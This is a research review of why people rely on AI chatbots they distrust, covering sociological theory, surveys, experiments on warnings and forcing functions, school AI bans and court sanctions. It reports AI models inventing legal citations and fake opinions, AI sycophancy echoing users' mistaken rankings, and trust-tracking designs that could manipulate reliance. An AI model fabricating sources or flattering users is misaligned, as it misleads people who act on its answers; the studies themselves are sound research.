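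Eyal (2019), in *The Crisis of Expertise*, observes that no society has relied on experts more than today's, even as suspicion of them has grown. Eyal points out that experts have given people good reasons for doubt, though some commentators blame resentment. American regulators treated the sweetener cyclamate as safe for decades, then banned it in the early 1970s as a cause of cancer. In the mid-1980s consumers heard that it might not cause cancer, and a year later that it was unsafe when combined with saccharin. A shopper could reasonably doubt the next announcement but still had no way to test a sweetener at home.

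Unlike the systems in Giddens's examples, chatbots are something many people can still do without. In NORC's survey, 38 per cent of adults said they never use AI in their personal lives. Chatbots also have no equivalent of an airline's cabin crew, whose nervousness passengers might notice when something goes wrong.

### Dependence that looks like trust

In *¿Pueden las ovejas pastar seguras?*, the Spanish translation of his 1990s essay "May the Sheep Safely Graze?", Wynne (2004) objects that Giddens confuses trust with dependence. People may privately doubt experts but not protest because they see no practical way to act on their doubts. An observer may then mistake their silence for trust.

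One of Wynne's examples is a 1989 study of people living near hazardous chemical plants in the United Kingdom. Most said they would ask the company first for information about the risks, yet they trusted it less than any other source they were asked about. They would ask the company because they thought it had a duty to inform the public, and asking was a way to hold it to that duty. A researcher who recorded only where they would turn for information would have wrongly concluded that they trusted the company most.

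Wynne concludes that the residents depended so heavily on the company's experts that they had to act as if they trusted them. This is an early example of people depending heavily on experts they trusted little, but it does not show that the residents deferred to those experts. They considered the company reliable only while someone watched it closely, and asking a company for information does not mean accepting its answer.

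He makes a similar point about Buffalo Creek, an Appalachian mining community where a coal company's dam failed in 1972 and caused a devastating flood. Research by the sociologist Kai Erikson suggested that the miners had long known the company treated them badly, and blamed themselves for depending on it. Their silence before the disaster was therefore poor evidence that they trusted the company.

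Wynne's criticism is partly unfair, since Giddens also writes about scepticism and the lack of alternatives. But the two disagree about how much trust people had in the first place. Giddens thinks schools teach a general respect for technical knowledge. Wynne thinks the public was ambivalent all along, and cites research showing that British people distrusted and opposed the nuclear industry well before the public disputes of the 1970s.

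The comparison with AI works best for people who have little choice about using it, such as employees whose managers require it. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* describes farmers in Cumbria who faced restrictions on their sheep after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, whatever they thought of the scientists' advice. The comparison is weaker for someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, because they can easily use a cookbook instead.

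### Numbers in place of judgement

Giddens and Wynne explain why people keep relying on experts they doubt. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, which restates his book *Trust in Numbers*, argues that distrust of experts can give authority to impersonal rules of calculation, because institutions adopt such rules when others don't trust their judgement. For example, a panel of wise officials might set each person's taxes more fairly than a tax code does. But people would soon suspect the officials of favouritism, so governments write detailed rules instead.

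Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the benefits of its flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Power companies and railways, which disliked competing with public projects, challenged the Corps' figures before Congress. The Corps also fought the Bureau of Reclamation over a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies calculated its benefits by different methods and got contradictory results.

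The fight lasted more than a decade, and a uniform method seemed to be the way to avoid another. Government agencies gave up some of their freedom in planning and brought in economists to apply the new methods. Porter argues that people trust such calculations largely because they assume that rules dictate the results, leaving the experts little room to favour anyone.

Accountants resisted the same change. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures often mislead without an expert's interpretation. Regulators, who feared that investors would lose confidence in company accounts without standard categories, largely won. Numbers can therefore gain authority even when experts have good reason to think them misleading. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that practitioners privately know about the errors and pitfalls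 in numbers that their fields present as objective.

If distrust of human judgement helped cost-benefit analysis gain acceptance, it might do the same for AI. But a chatbot lacks much of what made the rules Porter describes credible. The railways could read the Corps' method, dispute an interest rate and redo the calculation. A chatbot may change its answer when a question is reworded, and its user cannot retrace how it produced either answer. It is closer to an expert who uses discretion than to a tax code, although people may still see it as neutral because it is a machine.

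The three accounts lead to different predictions:

| Account | What happens when trust falls | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Giddens | People leave if it is easy to do so, and otherwise carry on, perhaps with more cynicism | Many people abandon a system that is very costly to leave |
| Wynne | Reliance changes little until people have a practical way out, because it never depended on much trust | Reliance falls along with trust, although people have no new alternative |
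| Porter | Authority moves from personal judgement to impersonal procedures | Distrust of human judgement does nothing for the standing of such procedures |

### Does distrust of people raise trust in AI?

Porter wrote about institutions under political attack. Some researchers have applied his idea to individuals, proposing that people who distrust other people or institutions turn to AI as a substitute. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) tested this across 38 countries by combining the World Values Survey with the survey by Gillespie and colleagues. In countries where people trusted one another less, they tended to trust AI more (r = −0.346).

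That correlation accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation between countries. With only 38 countries, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.60 to −0.03, so the true correlation could be substantial or close to zero. National income or experience with AI could also explain the correlation. A correlation between countries does not show that the distrustful people within each country are the ones who trust AI.

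In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge. For each one, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide. They chose adults 35 per cent of the time, AI 28 per cent and peers 25 per cent. AI was most popular for factual questions.

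The researchers then built statistical models for three situations in which students preferred AI. Students who had less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI, but the models predicted individual choices poorly. Given one student who chose AI and one who did not, the models would correctly identify the one who chose AI only 54 to 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The models also used information such as age and use of technology, so trust alone might have predicted choices less accurately.

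A fourth model did better, at 74 per cent, when it predicted which students were in the group that chose AI most. But that group chose AI only 33 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for everyone. The study is too weak to support the claim in its title, though the idea is worth testing on a larger sample.

Other research, however, links distrust of institutions to distrust of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a study in Taiwan in which people with low trust in government and business also had lower trust in AI. It cites cross-national research which found that people with little trust in national institutions tend to be sceptical of AI too. They may see AI as a product of the institutions they distrust. Both patterns could be real, since people who distrust their neighbours may turn to a chatbot, but distrust of big companies is a reason to avoid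 one.

People who distrust government do not necessarily support its use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,198 people, who each considered decisions about tax, welfare and bail. Their average trust in government was 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. They wanted the government to use less AI in 49 per cent of responses and more in 19 per cent. The experiment does not directly test whether people turn to AI in place of a government they distrust, because that government would still be the one using the AI.

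American politics offers a better comparison, since Republicans trust the traditional news media much less than Democrats do. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026), a survey of 2,954 adults in October 2025, found that 22 per cent of Republicans and 19 per cent of Democrats had got political information from a chatbot in the past week. Only about one in ten in either party trusted chatbots for it most of the time. If distrust of the press led people to use AI, Republicans should use it noticeably more than Democrats for political information. The difference in use was close to null, although the two parties differ in many ways besides their trust in the press.

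Some polls find that people trust AI more than certain human authorities. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, more people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests than trusted faith or community leaders. CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) reports that almost 40 per cent of respondents would trust an AI more than a person to weigh their interests fairly, while about 31 per cent preferred a person. But these results do not show that people trust AI because they distrust their leaders.

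Thinking about AI could also affect how much people trust human institutions. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports research in which thinking about AI decisions made people more aware of human biases. To test whether distrust of institutions causes deference to AI, researchers could show a randomly chosen half of participants a real failure by a public body. They could then give everyone the same AI advice, some of it wrong, and compare how often each group followed it without checking.

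### News that people follow without trusting it

News is a useful test of what happens when people have several sources and trust none of them much. Shin notes that public trust in traditional news organisations has declined. Yet more than 70 per cent of Americans had used them for political information in the past week, while 37 per cent trusted them at least most of the time. So at least a third of adults used traditional media without trusting them that much (70 − 37 = 33). Differences between groups show how loosely use follows trust:

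| Group | Used traditional media in the past week | Trust them at least most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 62% | About 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 80% | About 40% |
| Democrats | 81% | More than half |
| Republicans | 73% | About a quarter |
| Independents | 59% | Similar to Republicans |

Young and old people trust traditional media about equally, but their use differs by 18 points. Young people have moved to social media, which 89 per cent of them had used for political information, compared with 62 per cent of the oldest group. They don't trust social media more than traditional media, since only 34 per cent trust it most of the time. This fits Giddens and Wynne's emphasis on alternatives, but it also suggests that people may switch sources without trusting the new one more. Trust may still have some effect on use, since Democrats are at least 25 points more likely than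 Republicans to trust traditional media and 8 points more likely to use them.

*Diverging associations of traditional versus social media with government trust* uses 20 survey waves from the United States and Germany to look at changes over time, because a single survey cannot show whether people change sources after they lose trust. In Germany, lower trust in government came before higher use of social media. Distrust may therefore lead people to turn to other sources, although supporters of opposition parties may both distrust the government and prefer different media for political reasons.

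A newspaper gives all its readers the same story, so rival journalists and the people in the story can publicly correct its errors. A chatbot answers one person's question, and *Exploring Engagement With Complex Information* (Taddicken, Greussing and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also fits the answer to what the user seems to need. Other people may therefore never see the mistake. People can also follow the news for years without acting on it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a pill has a decision to make. High use of distrusted news is therefore weak evidence that people will act on AI answers they distrust.

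### Privacy and the choices people make online

Online privacy seems an even closer parallel, because people say they are worried about their data and then give it away. Researchers call this the privacy paradox. The legal scholar Daniel Solove objects that it compares a general attitude with specific choices. A woman may care a great deal about privacy and still tell an online shop her shoe size. Her choice shows something about how risky she thinks it is to tell that shop her shoe size, but very little about how much she values privacy overall. Ajzen and Fishbein described the same mismatch for attitudes in general.

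Even if Solove's objection is right, people may still disclose some information without much thought. Irlenbusch describes research in which privacy concerns had less influence on what people disclosed when they were mentally tired, in a good mood or making little effort to think. In another study, people avoided learning about the privacy consequences of their choices when the information would be uncomfortable. Someone who clicks "accept" when tired may therefore disclose more than they would after thinking about it.

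It is also hard to tell from prices how much people value privacy. Irlenbusch cites experiments in which many people had stable preferences in simple choices but struggled to express those preferences as consistent sums of money. In other research, people asked for more in return for their data when paid in money than when paid in goods. Someone who gives an app their location in exchange for a free game might not sell that information for the price of the game.

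Competition can also lead people to disclose more. In one experiment, people shared more personal information when doing so gave them a strategic advantage and they could compare themselves with others.

Giving people more control does not always make them more cautious. In a large field experiment that Irlenbusch reviews, consent forms that complied with European privacy law gave people more information and control, and people then allowed more use of their data. They may have understood the consequences better and accepted them, or the appearance of control may have reassured them.

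Privacy is a poor guide to AI partly because disclosure itself exposes a person to harm, and they may not be able to take the information back. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can still ignore the answer, although they may have disclosed something by asking. The harm from lost privacy is also often delayed and hard to trace, and it falls partly on other people. In one study that Irlenbusch cites, people were less willing to sell their data once they learned that doing so would compromise others' privacy.

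Someone who gets the wrong train time from a chatbot will find out at the station, but he may never learn which company used his data to set his ticket price. Distrust should therefore affect whether people rely on AI for train times more than it affects whether they share their data. Relying on AI is more like sharing data when errors in the answers stay hidden.

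## Warnings, sceptical instructions and forced pauses

People often rely on AI answers that they say they distrust, so more distrust might not change what they do. Many chatbots still display a warning that their answers can be wrong, and some schools teach pupils to question AI. Researchers have tested such measures, along with designs that force people to stop and think. Measures that lower reliance can also lead to worse decisions, because people may reject good advice along with bad.

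### When more doubt leads to better decisions

Suppose a woman and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. She switches to its answer 80 per cent of the time when it is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong. She gets 72 questions right, 64 by switching and 8 by keeping her own answer. Then a warning makes her a quarter less likely to switch, whether the AI is right or wrong. Her over-reliance falls, because she now follows only 45 per cent of the wrong answers. But she also follows only 60 per cent of the right ones, and her score drops to 59. If the AI had been right on only 20 questions, the same warning would have raised her score from 48 to 56.

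Let a be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. If a warning lowers acceptance of right answers by r percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by w points, it improves decisions only when

(1 − a) × w > a × r

If the AI is right in 80 per cent of its disagreements with users, a warning improves their accuracy only if it increases their rejection of wrong advice by more than four times as many percentage points as their rejection of right advice. Experimenters often make the advice wrong half the time, and then the increase only has to be larger for wrong advice than for right advice. A warning that helps in such an experiment could therefore do harm with a chatbot that is usually right.

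When the AI is usually right, doubt helps only if people become more selective about which answers they accept, and they need some sign of which answers are wrong to do that. A general warning doesn't provide one, though it may prompt people to look for it.

### Warnings that AI can be wrong

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to play the part of a doctor and classify pictures of fictional tissue samples as healthy or diseased, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 samples and mislabelled the ten that had one particular mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

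In an experiment with 198 people, about half first read that AI systems are "not infallible" and can make biased or wrong recommendations. Those who read this warning misclassified about 17 per cent of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 30 per cent for those who did not. The warning had much less effect in a repeat with 243 people, some of whom worked without AI. On the same kind of sample, the error rates were 32 per cent with AI and a warning, 35 per cent with AI and no warning, and 4 per cent without AI.

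Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people after the AI was switched off. The warned group's error rate was then 15 per cent, which was not significantly higher than the 6 per cent among people who had never used the AI. The unwarned group's rate of 24 per cent was significantly higher than that 6 per cent. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

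These experiments also provide little evidence about whether warnings make people reject good advice, because the task was so easy that someone who ignored a correct label could usually see the right answer anyway.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, used harder tasks. In four experiments at Paderborn University and online, 131 people either sorted geometric figures by rules they had to work out from examples, or judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. They did the task alone in one session and with advice said to come from an AI in another. Everyone read that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. One group also read that human intuition is useful for spotting these errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

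This sceptical instruction hardly changed reliance. When the advice contradicted the answer people had given alone and was right, they switched to it in 74 per cent of cases, with or without the instruction. When the advice was wrong, they switched in 34 per cent of cases with the instruction and 35 per cent without it.

The instruction did not improve decisions either. Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, a score for how well someone tells two categories apart, where 0 means guessing. The advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the sceptical group and by 0.89 in the other, and this difference is well within the margin of uncertainty. The sceptical group gained slightly less from right advice, and wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit. Peters and Scharlau state in the abstract that the instruction worsened performance, but their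 results support only the claim that it did not help and may have slightly worsened it.

The simulated AI's accuracy started at about 90 per cent, fell in steps to 45 per cent, and then returned to 90. People's performance recovered fully once the advice improved. According to the abstract, their reported trust rose after the advice got worse, but the results section and the conclusion describe a fall. The signs in the regression table seem to fit the abstract, but the direction remains uncertain until the researchers resolve the contradiction.

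Participants in Paderborn read the instruction once, before they started. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer that appeared with every answer. In this experiment, 400 Americans answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information". Two other groups saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted or with the final answer left out. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions after first disagreeing with it:

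| Form of the advice | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

People who saw the disclaimer followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often. Perhaps the disclaimer led them to reread the AI's argument, which on a logic question can expose a mistake in the reasoning. If so, a general warning can help people who can check the answer themselves.

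But the result may be a fluke. The researchers measured selectivity by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. They made twelve comparisons with this ratio across both tasks, and only this one reached significance. None of the three designs significantly improved final accuracy. In the jar task, the disclaimer made people give the advice less weight, but their estimates were no more accurate. The effect could also fade as users get used to a warning that never changes.

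### Stated accuracy rates

A warning can also state how often an AI is wrong. In another experiment, with 175 students, Vicente and Matute told some that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80 per cent were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The first group misclassified 13 per cent of the samples on which the AI was wrong, the second 20 per cent and the third 29 per cent.

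Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate, but the two wordings did not produce significantly different results. The only significant difference was between students who read the error rate and those who got no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted task. Earlier research by Kim and Song, which they cite, found that people who saw either wording were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations than people who got no information, and that the choice of wording made no difference.

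The students who got no figure later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22 per cent of the time. The true rate was 17 per cent, and their estimate was the closest of the three groups, but they had followed wrong advice more often than the others. People can know roughly how often a source errs without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

An AI's accuracy rate can even be a reason to defer more if it is higher than the user's own, according to the track-record argument for deference. The rate also may not apply to the question at hand. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a score of 85 per cent on a standard AI test may mean little to an ordinary user.

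### Signs that a particular answer is wrong

A warning that appeared mainly on wrong answers should make people more selective. The highlighting in the experiment with logic questions was an attempt at this, marking in red or pink the words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. The share of wrong advice that people followed fell by 18 percentage points, but the share of right advice they followed also fell, by 14 points. By the formula, that is an improvement only if the AI is wrong in more than about 44 per cent of disagreements (14/32). The true threshold is higher still, because each question had five options, so someone who rejects a wrong answer may keep another wrong one.

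People who saw the highlighting also gained more confidence when they had wrongly followed or rejected the AI than when they had chosen correctly. One problem is that a low word probability is a poor sign of error. A model may have the fact right but give a word a low probability because several other words would have worked just as well.

Plain language may work better. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with words such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the phrasing. Steyvers and colleagues found that such wording helps people spot wrong answers when it matches the model's internal confidence. A chatbot that expressed doubt about every answer would only repeat the general warning.

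People can judge an answer even better if they can see the evidence for it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* also cites a study in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources encouraged people to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, source passages helped people catch more errors than an AI's explanation did. Using the passages also took less time than searching the full article, although the full article may work better for complicated answers.

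So general doubt usually doesn't make people more selective about which answers they accept, though the disclaimer result suggests it can when they are able to check the reasoning themselves. Information about a particular answer can also make them more selective if it differs between right and wrong answers and people understand it.

### Teaching people to question AI

Training could teach people to find errors as well as suspect them. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, and practised judging and improving prompts (the instructions a user types). Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the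 prompts left out important information.

| Behaviour or result | With workshop | Without workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils who had attended the workshop rejected more of the poor prompts, and the small difference for good prompts could be due to chance, but their overall ability to tell good prompts from poor ones was not significantly higher. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop, so the groups may have differed beforehand, for instance in science ability.

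Pupils who had not attended the workshop did about 4 points worse on a problem when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Pupils who had attended showed no such drop. Scepticism may therefore be harmful when people don't know how to replace what they reject.

The workshop hardly changed what pupils said about AI, including how reliable they thought it was. Their answers also did not predict how they used the chatbot or how well they scored (r = 0.01 for the score). So training may change how people use AI without changing how much they say they trust it.

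The pupils practised writing prompts and judging responses but did not check facts against outside sources, so the study cannot show whether training helps people catch false claims. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Puppart and Aru, who report that a short literacy course did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

Sometimes the error starts with the user. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied what happens when people reveal a mistaken view and the AI goes along with it. A man who asks a chatbot to comment on his ranking of survival equipment may get his own mistakes back as advice. Training users in AI literacy and prompting made the AI copy fewer wrong rankings, but users' errors still spread into its replies. Doubting the AI would not help such a user much unless he also doubted his own ranking.

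### Answering first, or having to wait

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think whether or not they feel doubtful. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did.

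They also found that people tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them perform better, so a company that wants satisfied customers may avoid the designs that work. The benefit went mainly to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. People who dislike such effort gained less, although they may be the most likely to accept an answer without checking it.

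In one forcing design, people answer before they see the advice. This gives them an opinion to compare with the AI's, but it does not always prevent over-reliance. All participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* answered first, and when the AI's answer was wrong and differed from their own, those who saw plain advice still switched to it 56 per cent of the time.

A stricter version leaves out the AI's conclusion, and people must work it out from the reasoning. On the logic questions, this cut acceptance of wrong advice by 19 percentage points and acceptance of right advice by 8. The second figure could be due to chance, but if both are accurate, the design helps only when the AI is wrong in more than about 30 per cent of disagreements (8/27). In the jar task, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. Relative to their first answer, they spent nearly twice as long on the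 advice as people who saw it in full. Some apparently didn't bother to finish the sum, and by the broadest measure of reliance, the group made less use of good advice.

An optional pause may avoid annoying people, but few may take it. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) sometimes let participants postpone a decision about a supposed AI classification and see the image again later. Only 12 of about 50 participants ever postponed a decision, too few to show whether the delay improved their decisions.

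### Measures that depend on the user's trust

The measures so far are the same for everyone, although someone who already rejects most advice does not need another warning. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore varied what laypeople and doctors saw according to their latest trust rating. The next piece of advice came with an explanation supporting the AI's answer if the rating was below 5 out of 10, and with a counter-explanation, one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong, if it was above 8. For a diagnosis of bronchitis, a reason might be that another illness would also fit the symptoms.

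Both measures improved decisions in both groups. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31 per cent, depending on the task and how well the AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy. They also made final decisions 10 to 19 per cent more accurate. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent and made final decisions 8 to 20 per cent more accurate. The combined rate of over- and under-reliance also fell, so the gains did not come only from people following more or less advice overall.

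The timing of explanations seems to have mattered. Doctors made worse decisions when they saw supporting explanations with every piece of advice. Laypeople who always saw counter-explanations from an overconfident AI did worse at moments of high trust than those who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant explanations expose people to many misleading ones, and that people examine counter-explanations less closely when these always appear.

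They also tested pauses that gave no new information, with laypeople only. When trust was high, participants had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer. This reduced over-reliance and improved their decisions. When trust was low, a message saying that the AI was thinking appeared for 10 seconds before the advice, which did not help. The difference makes sense, because only participants with high trust had advice to think about while they waited. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, which may account for part of their benefit.

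Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but one used Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta, with 30 laypeople in each group. Adapting to trust reduced under-reliance when trust was low from 65 to 44 per cent, and over-reliance when trust was high from 56 to 42 per cent. In those cases, the share of correct decisions rose from 58 to 68 per cent.

These are the most encouraging results for any of the measures, but they depend on users getting feedback after every problem and repeatedly reporting their trust, both of which are rare with ordinary chatbots. Each group was also small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople.

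Srinivasan and Thomason treat over- and under-reliance as equally bad, though they note that a company selling an AI system to doctors may worry more about over-reliance because it could be liable for the harm. A company that earns money from use might worry more about under-reliance. It could show supporting explanations to doubtful users and withhold counter-explanations from trusting ones, which would increase reliance whether or not that was warranted. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against manipulating people this way, and want developers to tell users when an assistant is tracking their trust.

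## How public distrust leads to rules and bans

A rule can take away a decision that a warning leaves to the reader. If a school blocks chatbots on its laptops, a pupil who would have accepted a chatbot's answer can't get one there. Public distrust could therefore reduce AI's authority even if individual users kept deferring, as long as the distrust led to effective rules.

### Leaving and complaining

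The economist Albert Hirschman argued in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that people disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. Someone who deletes a chatbot from her phone is using exit. A mother who petitions the school board to keep chatbots out of lessons is using voice, even if she still asks one for recipes at home.

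Refusing to use AI does little to protect people from AI that somebody else has chosen. Rutgers found that 31 per cent of employed adults say their job requires them to use AI. Between 45 and 54 per cent of adults think nobody should use it in decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority. A job applicant who shares this view and doesn't want a program to score her CV can either not apply to employers that use one or ask for a rule against it.

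Hirschman also argued that exit can weaken voice. When the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the state school loses its most persistent critics. AI companies may likewise hear mostly from satisfied users once sceptics have left. But people who avoid chatbots can still take part in the politics of AI by voting and signing petitions.

### From opinion to rule

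In the Rutgers poll, 59 per cent of adults wanted strict regulation of AI, including majorities in both parties, and 25 per cent wanted minimal regulation. That majority may still not get its way, because politicians care about which voters would act on their opinion. Suppose an electorate of 1,000 splits the same way. If 2 per cent of the 590 people who want strict rules would change their vote over the issue, and 10 per cent of the 250 who want minimal rules would, a candidate who backs strict rules gains about 12 votes and loses 25.

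Companies also have more reason to fight a rule than voters have to fight for it, since each company would bear a large cost and each voter would get a small benefit. If the rule passes anyway, someone has to enforce it. And a rule that requires a person to approve AI's output changes little if that person approves everything.

Many people who want rules doubt that the government can provide good ones. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 67 per cent had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively. In the Rutgers poll, 59 per cent wanted strict regulation. Together, the polls imply that at least a quarter of adults hold both views (59 + 67 − 100 = 26), though the Rutgers sample was not random.

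Smaller institutions can act without waiting for a legislature. Some law schools, including Berkeley's, now bar AI from most coursework (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), and school districts have gone further.

### School bans in New York City and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States each restricted student use of generative AI for one year. New York City banned it through eighth grade (about age 14), which affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of its pupils. Its high schools may use a limited set of approved tools. Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Together the bans cover about 2 per cent of American public school pupils, and most other districts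 still permit some use.

New York also restricted how school staff use AI. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) describes the plan as officials presented it just before its release. Under that plan, teachers may not use AI to grade, manage crises or decide who graduates or moves up a year, but they may still use it to plan lessons and translate. A teacher can discard a lesson plan, whereas a grade goes on a child's record, so the policy lets AI advise teachers but not make the final decision.

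The order of events in New York suggests that complaints caused the ban. In March the district proposed a looser policy that left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. Thousands of parents petitioned for a moratorium. Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", said he had heard parents' concerns, and told principals to stop buying software until new rules were ready. Those rules gave the campaigners much of what they had asked for.

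The link between public pressure and the moratorium is less clear in Los Angeles. Parents there had campaigned too, but the announcement surprised them and the school board. Members of the group Schools Beyond Screens had come to a committee meeting to demand action and had to turn their speeches into thanks. The day before, *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026) had explained how readers could help decide the policy. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) notes that the district had already limited screen time that summer and that its own AI platform, launched in 2024, had failed. Officials may have been acting on that experience as much as on public pressure.

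The campaigners worried more about what AI does to people than about wrong answers, and this kind of distrust grew most clearly in the polls. Martina Meijer, a New York teacher who wants the ban to cover high schools as well, cited teenagers' mental health and the tendency of "even adults to lean on these chatbots" as free therapy. She fears that pupils will rely on chatbots too much, which could happen even if the answers are accurate.

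Both districts have backed away from restrictions before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it a month later. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if the districts try to back away again, because parents and teachers now have coalitions that did not exist then.

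Reports from September came too early to show whether students comply with the bans. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that software blocks the tools on student laptops and tablets in Los Angeles, so compliance on those devices depends little on students' willingness. But Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, notes that students can still open ChatGPT on their own phones and accounts at home. The bans are therefore likely to reduce AI use in class much more than in homework, which students usually do without a teacher nearby.

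### Invented citations in court filings

Courts have mostly let people use AI and punished them for relying on its answers without checking them. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers at a New York firm used ChatGPT for research because, they said, their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty.

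Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of such decisions from around the world. It includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, along with a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It held 129 cases around the middle of 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) and 712 at the end of that year (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 in late November.

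A running total can only go up, so the number of new cases in each quarter is more informative:

| Period in 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
| 1 October to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

This apparent steady fall may not be real, because Charlotin finds some decisions months after courts issue them. The 2026 cases add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) quotes totals from the same autumn that leave almost the same number, 939. But the database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so about a quarter of the 944 were found later. If the July to September figure were also missing a quarter of its cases, the true number would be about 500, and there would be no fall. The missing share is probably smaller, because Charlotin had already had almost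 eight weeks to find those cases. The figure for October and November is the least reliable.

The largest penalties have risen. ComplexDiscovery reports that early in 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit imposed a $30,000 fine, and that one lawyer's sanctions and costs in Oregon came to about $110,000. In June the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Most penalties are far lighter. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers up to 12 October. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of them and ordered a payment in 158. The median payment was $3,000.

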